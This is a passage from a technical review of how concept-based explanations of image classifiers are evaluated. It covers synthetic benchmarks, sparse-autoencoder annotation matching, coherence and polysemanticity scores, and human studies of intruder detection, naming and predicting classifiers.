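Yeh and colleagues drew images containing up to 15 different shapes, such as a cross. Each shape appears in half of the images, independently of the others, with a random colour and position. Every image has 15 yes-or-no labels, which depend only on the first five shapes. For example, label 9 is "yes" when shape 3 is present, and label 4 is "yes" when exactly one of shapes 2 and 3 is present. A good method should return only the first five shapes.

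A network that gets all the labels right must have information about these shapes. Label 9 shows whether shape 3 is present, label 4 then shows whether shape 2 is, and labels 7 and 15 do the same for shapes 5 and 4, respectively. Shape 1 is the only one that can sometimes be added or removed without changing any label, which is the case in one image out of eight.

Yeh and colleagues compared their own method, which trains concepts for completeness, with k-means, PCA and two versions of ACE, one using square patches and the other using segments. Each method returned five concepts. Twenty graduate students looked at the ten patches closest to each concept and chose which of the 15 shapes the patches had in common. Each student judged two methods, so each method had eight judges.

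For each shape, an automatic score measured how well the best concept predicted whether the shape was in an image, based on the concept's strongest match anywhere in that image. Guessing would score 0.5, since each shape appears in half of the images.

| Method | Deciding shapes found, out of 5 | Answers matching the most common one, out of 5 | Automatic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeh and colleagues | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.98 |
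| PCA | 3.9 | 4.4 | 0.88 |
| k-means | 3.8 | 4.8 | 0.86 |
| ACE, patches | 3.0 | 4.6 | 0.74 |
| ACE, segments | 2.8 | 4.8 | – |

Five shapes picked at random would include 1.7 deciding ones on average, so every method did better than chance. Presumably the network had already learned to ignore most of the irrelevant shapes. The students agreed almost as often about concepts from the worse methods, so agreement on what a concept shows does not indicate that the concept matters.

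Among the weaker methods, ACE returned the same shape more than once, PCA returned a concept whose ten patches each contained two shapes, and k-means returned a concept unrelated to the deciding shapes. ACE also uses TCAV scores, which can miss a shape whose effect depends on other shapes.

The result is good evidence that training for completeness can find the right parts, but the test suits the method. Training adjusts the concepts until they recover the labels, and these five shapes determine the labels, while k-means and PCA never see the labels directly.

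### The same shapes in a bottleneck model

To evaluate BotCL, Wang and colleagues regenerated the shape images, using 18,000 for training and 2,000 for testing. They counted a shape as covered by a concept when it overlapped the region where the concept's attention was above 0.9. The concept's coverage of a shape is the share of test images with such an overlap, out of those where the concept is active. They then paired concepts with the five deciding shapes to maximize total coverage.

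Here, completeness measures how well each concept covers its paired shape, not how much accuracy the concepts recover. Purity measures whether a concept covers only one shape, and distinctiveness measures how much the concepts differ in what they cover.

| Concepts | Method | Completeness | Purity | Distinctiveness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | ACE | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.08 | – |
| 5 | k-means | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.22 | 65.2% |
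| 5 | PCA | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 57.1% |
| 5 | BotCL | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 83.5% |
| 15 | ACE | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.15 | – |
| 15 | k-means | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.27 | 74.7% |
| 15 | PCA | 0.43 | 0.16 | 0.29 | 64.5% |
| 15 | BotCL | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 99.8% |

With five concepts, BotCL had the highest accuracy but didn't lead on any of the three concept measures. With 15 concepts, it led on completeness and distinctiveness, while k-means had much purer concepts but was far less accurate. Wang and colleagues conclude that more concepts are generally better on every measure, although the completeness of ACE and PCA fell slightly.

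BotCL's impure concepts may result from its design. Its class scores are weighted sums of the concept scores, and a weighted sum can't compute whether exactly one of two shapes is present. If Wang and colleagues kept the original rules, no weighted sum of the five shapes can compute six of the 15 labels. To reach 99.8%, BotCL would need something more, such as a concept for "shape 2 and shape 3 together". The purity score would count that concept as a fault even though the model needs it.

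### Matching dictionary entries to human annotations

Coloured shapes on an empty background are much simpler than photographs. Collages are slightly more realistic. *Explaining Image Similarity with Automatically Extracted Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) pastes four small photographs of objects into a two-by-two grid, so the researchers know which objects each image contains. But collages don't test whether a method can find a detail within an object, such as the pattern on a bird's belly.

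In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used the bird attributes of CUB-200 and the object labels of COCO as known concepts. They trained four types of sparse autoencoder on image vectors from CLIP and DINOv2, with dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 entries. For each attribute, they then looked for the entries that were active on the images with that attribute.

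The comparison treats an entry as active whenever its strength is above zero. Precision P is the share of the entry's active images that have the attribute, and recall R is the share of the attribute's images in which the entry is active. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

It reaches 1 only if the entry is active in exactly the right images.

Feature splitting can spread one attribute over several entries, so Klotz and colleagues also match groups of entries:

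1. Pick the entry that best matches the attribute.
2. Cross off the images with the attribute in which this entry is active.
3. Pick the entry that best matches the images that are left, and add it to the group. The group counts as active when any of its entries is.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, but stop when a new entry no longer raises the group's F1 score or the group reaches its maximum size, normally three.

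They recommend picking entries by F0.5 = 1.25PR / (0.25P + R), which gives precision more weight than F1 does. An entry with low recall can still be useful because other entries can cover what it misses, but no later entry can remove a false match.

Suppose we have ten photographs of birds, and the birds in images 1 to 5 have striped bellies.

| Entry | Active in images | Precision | Recall | F1 | F0.5 |
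|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: stripes anywhere | 1 to 8 | 0.63 | 1 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| B: sparrows with striped bellies | 1 to 3 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| C: wrens with striped bellies | 4 and 5 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.57 | 0.77 |

If we pick by F1, we get A, which leaves no images to explain, and the score stays at 0.77. If we pick by F0.5, we get B and cross off images 1 to 3. C then matches the remaining two images exactly, and B and C together have an F1 score of 1.

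The method can combine narrow versions of a concept, but it can't build a concept from parts that must occur together. Klotz and colleagues give the example of a "striped belly" split into one entry for stripes and one for the belly. A group containing both would be active for every bird whose belly is visible, striped or not. (Their printed formula for the overall score joins the entries with "and" instead of "or". That would give B and C a score of zero, so it is presumably a misprint.)

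A larger dictionary is also more likely to produce a match by chance. The scores of untrained SAEs, whose weights are random, rose steadily with dictionary size, so Klotz and colleagues subtract the untrained score when they compare dictionaries of different sizes.

### Pairs of images that differ in one attribute

An entry can match an attribute without responding to it. One entry that matched "sports ball" was most active in four tennis pictures, one of which had no visible ball. If the entry responds to tennis in general, it will stay active when the ball is removed from a picture.

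Klotz and colleagues made two sets of image pairs to test this. In synCUB, an image-editing model changes one attribute of a bird, such as its breast pattern from solid to spotted, using a second photograph as a guide. In synCOCO, the model removes one kind of object from a scene. They didn't add objects, because a car in place of a table, for example, would look absurd. After filtering, synCUB has 2,933 pairs covering 43 attributes, and synCOCO has 2,534 pairs covering 79 kinds of object.

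The score for these pairs is called TAPAScore, short for targeted attribute perturbation alignment score. For each pair, we check whether the group of entries matched to an attribute is active (1) or inactive (0), and subtract the value before the edit from the value after it. We average this over all pairs, separately for the attributes added and the attributes removed:

TAPAScore = (average change for added attributes) − (average change for removed attributes)

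Suppose we change ten bellies from solid to striped. The "striped" group switches on in four pairs and off in one, an average change of 0.3. The "solid" group switches off in five and on in one, an average of −0.4. The score is 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, out of a maximum of 2. On synCOCO the maximum is 1, because nothing is added.

Some of the edits are flawed. For synCUB, people checked only the pairs that an automatic classifier had flagged. When reviewers later looked at a sample of unflagged pairs, without knowing whether they had been flagged, they rejected 10.7%. All the synCOCO pairs passed a human check, though usually only one person checked each pair.

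In 21% of cases on synCUB and 12% on synCOCO, groups switched on or off even though the edit should not have changed the attributes they were matched to. Klotz and colleagues call this drift low, which seems generous for the bird images in synCUB. Flawed edits may account for some of it.

### What larger dictionaries gain and lose

Before comparing SAEs, Klotz and colleagues checked whether each score separated a trained SAE from an untrained one and from random activations. On both birds and objects, the matching scores were clearly lower for the untrained SAE and the random activations, and TAPAScore fell almost to zero. Three existing scores failed at least part of this check. One measure of monosemanticity hardly changed, and another failed on the birds but worked on the objects. A measure of whether similar images stay close together was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained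 ones, which is not very surprising because random weights tend to preserve distances quite well.

The check is a minimal requirement, so it is alarming that published scores fail it. The two monosemanticity scores, though, were designed for single entries, not for averages over a whole SAE.

Larger dictionaries often matched the annotations better and responded worse to the edits. For TopK SAEs trained on CLIP's bird vectors, the match improved up to 2,048 entries, while TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. On COCO, the match improved with size for all four types and levelled off at about 512 to 1,024 entries. Beyond that, TAPAScore fell for TopK and BatchTopK, but for JumpReLU it fell only at 4,096 entries. Matryoshka SAEs kept improving up to 2,048 entries but had lower scores overall.

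Feature splitting is a likely explanation. An entry that responds to only one species with a striped belly helps match the annotation "striped belly", but painting stripes on another species won't activate it.

Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size, but this advice may not apply to SAEs trained on much more data. CUB-200 has only about 6,000 training images, very few for a dictionary of 4,096 entries, and two SAE types reconstructed test images less accurately as the dictionary grew. With DINOv2, the response to edits also fell less as dictionaries grew, and Matryoshka SAEs responded best at the largest sizes.

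To set an upper bound for comparison, Klotz and colleagues trained a linear classifier for each attribute on the original image vectors, using the annotations as labels. On the birds, every type of SAE scored well below these classifiers. Some gap is expected because SAEs are trained without labels, but its size shows that the vectors contain much more information about the attributes than the matched entries isolate.

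The annotations also limit the results. For "orange upperparts", three of the four birds with the highest strengths had orange underparts instead, so the entries matched the colour but not its position. For "purple underparts", which few birds have, none of the top four images showed a bird with that feature.

### Whether a named concept is present, and where

Researchers can also use annotations to check the explanation of a single image. *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett, 2025) tested a bottleneck model fitted to a trained bird classifier. The model's concept vectors come from labelled examples, as in TCAV, and its class scores are weighted sums of the concept scores. The same checks would work for discovered concepts once someone has named them.

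Concept existence is the share of the most important concepts that the annotations list as present in the image:

existence = (number of the top l concepts that are present) / l

The importance of a concept is its score multiplied by its weight for the predicted class. The most important concept was present in only 49% of all test images and 55% of correctly classified ones. For example, the most important concept for an American redstart, a bird with a black throat, was "white throat".

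Part of this seemingly terrible result may be legitimate. If "white throat" has a score of −2 and a weight of −1.5, it adds 3 to the score for a redstart because the throat isn't white. The model has used the concept sensibly, but a user who reads "white throat" as present will be misled. When Aysel and colleagues ranked concepts by their scores alone, the top one was present in 84% of the images, so the concept scores are much better than they appear from the explanations. A fairer test would count absences as possible answers. *CENDRe* (2026) does this for synthetic time series, treating the absence of each planted pattern as a separate concept.

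Concept location measures how often the brightest region of a concept's heatmap contains the centre of the right body part. When the region covered a twelfth of the image, the top concept was in the right place 13.3% of the time, compared with about 8.3% for a region placed at random. When it covered half the image, the figures were 59.0% and about 50%. The maps therefore did little better than chance. This is the more damaging result because it doesn't depend on how the explanation treats absent concepts.

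Aysel and colleagues describe the measures as sanity checks, which don't show whether an explanation is useful.

### Robots and Sudoku boards with a known rule

Real datasets don't show whether a bottleneck model fails because of its design or because of its concept labels. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) introduces two synthetic benchmarks in which researchers can control both. In one, a model sorts drawings of fictional robots into two types. Each robot has nine body features, such as a square or round head, and a known rule turns these features into probabilities for the two types.

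Skirzyński and colleagues used the benchmark to test the effect of an incomplete list of concepts. They simulated annotators who had seen only six of the ten kinds of foot and listed each as a separate concept. In the test set, 40% of the robots had feet of the other four kinds. The "discovered" concepts come from this simulation rather than a discovery algorithm, but an algorithm given the same images could also miss those four kinds.

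| Concepts | Accuracy | After correcting every concept |
|---|---|---|
| Those in the rule | 84.5% | 92.0% |
| The incomplete list | 77.6% | 85.7% |

An ordinary network reached 88% accuracy. With the right concepts, the bottleneck model surpassed that once someone had corrected its mistakes. It never did so with the incomplete list, because nobody can correct a missing concept. After all the corrections, the model correctly classified 92% of the robots with familiar feet and 77% of the others.

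The benchmark also reveals leakage. When CLIP supplied the concept labels, replacing the model's concept scores with the true values lowered accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%. Rounding the model's own scores to 0 or 1 lowered accuracy by a similar amount, so the model had evidently relied on extra information in the exact scores.

In the other benchmark, a model checks Sudoku boards with handwritten digits. It has 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block that must contain every digit once, and a board is valid only if all 27 hold. If each concept is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the rest, 24% of the boards have at least one error, and at 3%, 56% do. Skirzyński and colleagues saw a similar increase, from a quarter of the boards to more than half, when they lowered the image resolution.

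These benchmarks suit models trained on the planted concepts. Explaining an existing network is harder, because its training did not specify which concepts to use.

### A planted concept is a fact about the image

Suppose we add a top stroke to every 7, and a method returns "top stroke". The method has found something in the image, but the network may have recognised the 7 by the sharp corner below the stroke. In that case, a method that correctly returned "corner" would score lower on this test.

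*Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2026) shows that an explanation method can often find the rule planted in an image even when the classifier is usually wrong. The method, FLUENT, explains an image by choosing from a list of expert-written rules, such as "has a green head and no fuzzy hair". It trains a separate detector for each concept and picks the rule that best fits the detected concepts and the classifier's answer. On synthetic images with three classes and six rules, one classifier was right only 39.0% of the time, barely better than guessing. FLUENT still chose the planted rule for 69.7% of the images, and the class its rule implied was right for 85.3%.

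This is a success by the standard of recovery, but the rules can't be an accurate account of the classifier, since they give the correct class for many images that the classifier got wrong. Mirhaji and colleagues say that the rule doesn't reconstruct the classifier's reasoning. They also couldn't rule out that the models had used background cues.

Finding a concept inside a network isn't enough to explain how the network classifies images. In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, Lovering and Pavlick (2022) generated images in 18 classes, one for each combination of three layouts, three shapes and two kinds of outline. One class, for example, is ovals with clean outlines in a horizontal row. They tested five networks by training linear classifiers on the networks' output vectors, some to detect single concepts and others to predict the class.

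The concept detectors worked on classes they hadn't seen in training, with about 75% accuracy in the hardest setting. Lovering and Pavlick then removed a concept by deleting the direction that best separated it. The accuracy of detectors for that concept fell to roughly chance level, while detectors for the others mostly kept working. The results so far suggest that the networks represent layout, shape and outline as separate concepts.

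But the removal had little of the expected effect on class predictions. With layout deleted, a class predictor should confuse horizontal ovals with vertical ones, yet it still distinguished them far more often than chance. All five networks failed this test. Lovering and Pavlick suggest that a network may also represent combinations, such as "horizontal ovals", and that the class predictor uses those.

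The removal could also be at fault, since it deleted only one direction and a concept may occupy several. Deleting more directions damaged every concept, which we wouldn't expect if the concepts were cleanly separate. The experiment doesn't settle how these networks represent layout, but it shows that a concept can pass tests of detection and removal while the prediction depends on something else.

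### What interventions add

Changing the image shows whether the network's output depends on the planted concept. Lovering and Pavlick rendered the same arrangement of shapes in all 18 ways, so that two images could differ in layout alone. The class predictions were about 98% accurate on these images, so they must have depended on the planted differences.

Other training sets used colours that predicted the class, while the test images did not. When 99% of each class's training images shared one colour, accuracy with the pretrained networks fell to about 75%, compared with 5.6% for guessing. The predictions depended partly on colour, which a list of the shapes and layouts would not reveal.

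However, an edit to the image doesn't show which part of the network is responsible for the effect. TAPAScore also checks whether the matched entries respond to the edit, but CLIP and DINOv2 don't assign the images to classes in these tests, so there is no decision to explain. An entry can respond perfectly to a striped belly and still have no influence on a classifier later built on the same vectors.

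A stricter test would combine both kinds of intervention. Masking the top stroke of a 7 earlier lowered its probability from 86% to 30%. We could mask the stroke, set the discovered "top stroke" concept back to its original strength, and run the rest of the network. If the probability rises to 80%, restoring the concept has recovered 50 of the 56 points lost. If it stays at 30%, the missing stroke lowered the probability through other activations, and the concept is a poor explanation even though it matches the planted stroke in every image. The restored activations may be unlike any the network normally produces, so the result still needs to be compared with the effect of restoring a random concept by the same amount.

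## Judging whether concepts make sense: automatic scores and human studies

A concept can pass every test of faithfulness and still mean nothing to people. To test whether people understand it, researchers either compute how similar its images are or ask people directly. Human studies use three tasks: seeing what a set of images has in common, naming it, and predicting what the classifier will do. Given five horizontal strokes and a vertical one, almost anyone could pick out the vertical one, and most people would probably call the others "bars" or "top strokes". They might still be unable to predict how the classifier would label a 7 with no top stroke.

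### Scoring how alike the images are

The simplest automatic score is coherence. An image encoder, often DINOv2, turns each region that a concept highlights into a vector, and coherence is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of vectors.

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) introduced a monosemanticity score that compares whole images and gives more weight to those that activate the concept strongly:

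MS = Σ aₙaₘsₙₘ / Σ aₙaₘ, summed over all pairs of different images

Here sₙₘ is the similarity of images n and m, and aₙ is the concept's strength in image n, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Suppose a concept has a strength of 1 in one 7, 0.8 in another 7, 0.5 in a 5 and 0 in a 0. The 0 drops out, which leaves three pairs:

| Pair | Similarity | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two 7s | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
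| First 7 and the 5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Second 7 and the 5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.12 |

The score is 1.04 / 1.7 = 0.61, compared with 0.53 for the plain average of the three similarities. (The paper's printed formula divides by the number of pairs instead of the sum of the weights, which would give 0.17. Any concept that is inactive in most images would then score close to zero. The published scores go up to 1.00, so the researchers presumably divided by the weights.)

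In a test of the score against human judgment, 71 people chose which of two sets of images focused more on a single concept. Across 1,000 questions, the majority answer matched the score 79% of the time. Agreement was 56% when the two scores differed by less than 0.1 and 94% when they differed by more than 0.8. The score is therefore good at separating clear concepts from muddled ones, but little better than chance at ranking concepts with similar scores.

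The best single neuron in CLIP scored only 0.01, while the best entry in an SAE of the same size scored 0.57 or more. This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of SAEs. An ordinary neuron is somewhat active in almost every image, so its score is close to the average similarity of unrelated photographs, whatever its strongest images show. The best score in the largest dictionaries was 1.00, but an entry active in only two nearly identical photographs would also get 1.00. Klotz and colleagues also found that a score of this kind can hardly distinguish a trained SAE from an untrained one.

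### Counting descriptions and clusters

A concept that responds equally to wheels and dogs has low coherence, but so does a concept with a single meaning, such as stripes, if it responds to them on zebras, shirts and awnings. Two other scores are meant to count a concept's meanings. CBM-Bench (Alshami et al.) uses both, starting from the 15 images that activate the concept most strongly.

The concept polysemantic entropy (CPE) relies on language. A vision-language model describes the highlighted part of each image in short phrases, and the method merges phrases with the same meaning. If pᵢ is the share of description i and there are k different descriptions, then

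CPE = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log k

A score near 0 means that one description dominates, and a score of 1 means that all the descriptions are equally common. Suppose all 15 images show a woodpecker's head, and the model writes "beak" for five, "red crown" for five and "eye" for five. The CPE is 1, exactly as it would be for five beaks, five wheels and five keyboards. (This ignores the placeholder descriptions that the method adds when there are very few.)

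The visual polysemanticity score (VPS) doesn't use language. It turns the highlighted regions into DINOv2 vectors, sorts them into two to six clusters with k-means, and keeps the number of clusters that separates them best. The measure of separation is the silhouette, which for a single region is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is its average distance to the rest of its own cluster and b its average distance to the nearest other cluster. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.8, the silhouette is 0.75. If the average silhouette reaches a chosen threshold, the concept counts as polysemantic, and the VPS of a model is the share of its concepts that do.

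VPS has a serious flaw because it counts a concept as monosemantic even when its 15 regions have nothing in common. Such regions don't form clear clusters, so the silhouette is close to zero. A low VPS is therefore a good sign only when coherence is high. Alshami and colleagues also conclude that all the models look monosemantic at strict thresholds, but raising the threshold can only lower the VPS.

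### What CBM-Bench found

CBM-Bench compares five bottleneck models that learn without concept labels. Three use SAEs: DN-CBM (the model by Rao and colleagues), CFM (by Wittenmayer and colleagues) and MSAE (a Matryoshka SAE on image features). The other two are D-CBM, which clusters image segments, and SALF-CBM, which finds concepts by giving CLIP visual prompts.

The main datasets are CUB-200, PartImageNet and 4,737 Pascal-Part images with one annotated object each. The researchers also scored the models on 5,000 COCO images:

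| Model | Coherence on COCO (higher is better) | VPS on COCO (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| MSAE | 0.35 | 39% |
| CFM | 0.27 | 33% |
| D-CBM | 0.19 | 38% |
| DN-CBM | 0.19 | 62% |
| SALF-CBM | 0.16 | 65% |

Coherence was weak for every model on every dataset, and weaker on the two part datasets than on birds. MSAE had the highest average, but its concepts ranged from completely incoherent to highly coherent. D-CBM had a fairly low VPS and low coherence, as we would expect if many of its concepts picked out scattered regions.

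Some of these differences reflect how often a concept is active. The coherence score uses every image in which an SAE entry is active, not only the 15 strongest. On CUB-200, DN-CBM used 1,257 entries in total and about 615 per image, so an average entry was active in nearly half of the bird pictures, compared with 1.5% for CFM. An entry active in half of all bird pictures could hardly highlight the same thing in each. The two models without an SAE are at an even greater disadvantage, since the score treats all their concepts as active in every image. It is also hard to say how bad 0.19 is without a baseline, such as the score for randomly chosen regions.

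The two polysemanticity scores contradict each other. All five models scored as highly polysemantic on CPE, with CFM and MSAE among the worst, but those two had the best VPS results on all three main datasets. Alshami and colleagues trust VPS more because earlier user studies and their own examples suggest that these models' concepts mostly have one meaning. They suspect that describing images in words can merge things that look different, and that the cut-outs shown to the vision-language model are unreliable. The woodpecker example shows that descriptions can also split a single part into several.

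They then asked 45 people to judge 60 concepts. The correlation with these judgments was 0.51 for VPS and 0.18 for CPE, which supports VPS, though 0.51 is only a moderate correlation. The reported p-values, 0.023 for VPS and 0.002 for CPE, can't both be right if the two correlations cover the same concepts, because the stronger correlation should have the smaller p-value. With 60 concepts, a correlation of 0.18 would normally not be significant.

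CBM-Bench also measures whether the concept vectors of an SAE point in different directions, and all three SAE models did very well. The score is 1 minus the average similarity between vectors, with negative similarities counted as zero. High scores are weak evidence because, by my calculation, random directions in a space of 768 dimensions would score about 0.99, and adding an exact copy of every vector would hardly change that.

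Six models trained with concept labels had a different problem. Their concept accuracy on PartImageNet was 98% to 99%, though always answering "absent" would be right at least 87.5% of the time for a single object, because no kind of object has more than five of the 40 parts. But only about 16% of a typical concept's heatmap fell inside the right part on PartImageNet, and only 6% to 7% on Pascal-Part. A uniformly bright heatmap would average 7% on PartImageNet and 5% on Pascal-Part, because that is how much of the image a part covers on average, so the models' heatmaps barely located the parts in Pascal-Part.

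### When the judge is another network

Coherence, VPS and the monosemanticity score all normally use DINOv2 to measure how similar images are, so they depend on how well it does this. If DINOv2 gives a red head and a brown head nearly the same vector, a concept for red heads scores no better than one for heads in general. A good concept for stripes scores badly if DINOv2 gives zebras and striped shirts very different vectors. Applying these scores to digits is also risky, because an encoder trained on photographs might treat all pen strokes as much the same.

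The problem is worse when the concepts come from DINOv2. Images that strongly activate the same entry then share a component of their DINOv2 vectors by construction, so their vectors will tend to be similar even if a person sees no resemblance between the images.

Alshami and colleagues repeated the VPS calculation with an older DINO encoder and with a version of CLIP. CFM and MSAE still had the lowest VPS at low thresholds, but some rankings changed at higher ones. This supports the main result, but not small differences between models.

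### Seeing what images share

In the usual human test of coherence, participants try to find an intruder. Ghorbani and colleagues showed 30 people six image segments, five from one concept and one from elsewhere. The participants found the intruder 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% for concepts that people had labelled by hand, compared with 17% expected from guessing. They also distinguished four segments of one ACE concept from four random segments of the same class 96% of the time.

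These scores are so high that the test can hardly distinguish a good concept from an excellent one. *CRAFT* used a harder version, with five crops and an intruder from a different concept of the same class. The 36 machine-learning experts found the intruder 70% of the time, and the 37 non-experts 61%. Splitting the concepts into sub-concepts raised these rates to 75% and 67%, but only the gain for non-experts was statistically significant.

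Finding an intruder is also easier than judging whether two images show the same thing, because the intruder only has to be the most different image. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili, 2023) suggests that this difference matters a lot. In that study, people saw two patches from the same ACE concept alongside a pair from another method, and chose which pairs had similar regions, with "both" and "none" as options. They accepted the ACE pairs only 31% of the time. The images and the network were different from those in the ACE paper, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the question, but the 99% shouldn't be read as a general verdict on ACE.

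### Naming it

People can agree that images belong together without agreeing on why. When Ghorbani and colleagues asked for a one-word description of each ACE concept, 56% of participants on average gave the most common word or a synonym. For one concept, 19 of the 30 participants wrote "human" or "person" and eight wrote "face" or "head". A picture showing only a pair of hands would fit the first description but not the second.

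In a 2025 study, De Santis and colleagues asked 72 people to find intruders, choose another image that belonged to a concept, and name concepts in a word or two. Each person answered nine questions about LCBM and nine about BotCL. LCBM did better on all three tasks, by up to 25 percentage points for finding intruders and up to 64 points for choosing another image. The names people gave its concepts were also more similar to one another, as measured with a language model.

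The concepts came from several datasets, including the MNIST tasks, where LCBM's concepts are whole digits. An intruder among those is easy to spot and name, but recognising a set of 4s doesn't show that someone knows how the classifier uses them.

### Predicting the classifier

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested this last ability directly with 1,150 people. Participants saw five images with the classifier's answers and, in most groups, an explanation of each answer. They then predicted the classifier's answers for seven new images without any explanations. Each person did this three times. The usefulness of an explanation is

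utility = (accuracy of people trained with it) / (accuracy of people trained without it)

Hiding the explanations during the test prevents an explanation that simply encodes the answer from getting a perfect score. A control group saw maps of visually striking regions unrelated to the classifier, to check whether any picture at all makes people pay more attention.

There were three tasks. In one, the classifier told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow. In another, it separated two families of leaves that most people can't tell apart. In the third, it often confused kit foxes with red foxes. The classifier had misclassified half of the animal pictures shown, so a participant who simply named the right animal would score 50%.

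Colin and colleagues tested only saliency methods, but *CRAFT* later used the same experiment to test its own method and ACE. The table gives participants' accuracy, averaged over the three rounds. Grad-CAM is a widely used saliency method that produces coarse heatmaps.

| Explanation during training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Map unrelated to the classifier | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
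| Gradient map | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |
| ACE | 71.0% | 78.6% | 47.0% |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 84.8% | 84.6% | 52.8% |
| CRAFT, concepts and maps | 94.5% | 86.1% | 52.2% |

CRAFT's utility of 94.5 / 61.6 = 1.53 for huskies and wolves is impressive, but this is close to an ideal case for concepts because a single background that anyone can recognise explains most of the answers. For leaves, CRAFT was only about one point better than a plain gradient map. *CRAFT* reuses the results of earlier groups of participants instead of recruiting new ones, so such a small difference could easily come from differences between the groups.

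No method helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues had suggested that saliency maps fail there because they show where to look but not what to look for. If so, concepts should have helped, but people who saw CRAFT's or ACE's concepts did worse than people who saw no explanation. The difference between the foxes may have no simple description, or 15 training images may be too few to learn it, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

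Colin and colleagues also found that a standard deletion score predicted usefulness poorly. If anything, the saliency methods that scored as more faithful tended to be less useful. A good deletion score therefore can't replace a study with people, though faithfulness still matters because people would learn the wrong rule from a useful but unfaithful explanation.

Predictions can also be right for reasons that have little to do with understanding. Davoodi and colleagues showed people an image, the ten prototypes that matched it best, and a number for the class of each prototype. People then guessed which class the model had chosen. These are the results for ProtoPNet and two related models:

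| Model | Prototypes judged acceptable | Matches judged similar | Model's answer predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 66% | 40% | 96% |
| TesNet | 95% | 43% | 93% |
| ProtoPool | 61% | 32% | 49% |

People predicted ProtoPNet's answers almost perfectly, even though they usually saw no similarity between a prototype and the image part it had supposedly matched. They could do this by finding the class number that appeared most often near the top of the list of prototypes. The explanation stayed visible during the test, which Colin and colleagues had avoided. The researchers also kept only images for which ten prototypes were enough to reproduce the model's answer, so the task was easier than explaining the model on all images.

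Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers have replaced the participants with language models. *ConSim* (2025) gives a language model the explanations and some examples, then asks it to predict a text classifier's answers. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) found that concept explanations helped only slightly in such tests when the class names were visible. It suggests that this is because the language model mostly solves the classification task from its own knowledge. The same could happen with images, since a model that recognises a 7 can predict a good digit classifier's answer without reading the explanation. Replacing class names with numbers, or including many of the classifier's mistakes, would make it harder to predict the answers without the explanation.

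In the 2025 and 2026 studies described here, including the one on HU-MCD, people matched, compared, rated or named concepts. None of these studies had people predict an image classifier's answers, so the best evidence from human studies on such predictions is still several years old.

### Why an unused concept can look right

Participants in the intruder and naming tests see images but nothing about the classifier's decision, so these tests don't measure whether a concept affects that decision. A network's activations contain plenty of information that has little effect on its output. For example, asphalt mattered little for classifying police vans, but someone shown five of ACE's asphalt patches and a tyre would spot the tyre at once. For the same reason, the students in the synthetic-shapes test could agree on concepts that had no effect on the labels.

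People may also see a different pattern from the one the network responds to. For example, they may see the top stroke of a 7 when the network responds to the corner below it. More images of ordinary 7s wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the stroke and the corner nearly always occur together.

Even the highlighted region can mislead, because vision transformers mix information between patches. The activations at a bird's beak may also describe the rest of the bird. Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, replaced the pixels of a highlighted part with a uniform colour and measured how much of the evidence attributed to that part remained. In existing part-based classifiers, 75% to 95% did. A user could therefore see a high score next to a beak when most of that score didn't depend on the beak's pixels.

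They also ran the classifiers on each highlighted part without the rest of the image. Accuracy on CUB-200 fell by 33 to 82 percentage points. Isolated parts are unfamiliar inputs, which explains some of the drop, but retraining the last layers on them recovered only part of the loss.

Tomczyk and colleagues designed their own classifier to compute each part's score from that part alone, with separate scores for pairs of parts. After a part was covered, the classifier kept only 3% of the evidence. The scores it showed also matched the effect of removing a part much more closely, with a rank correlation of 0.94, compared with at most 0.34 for the other models.
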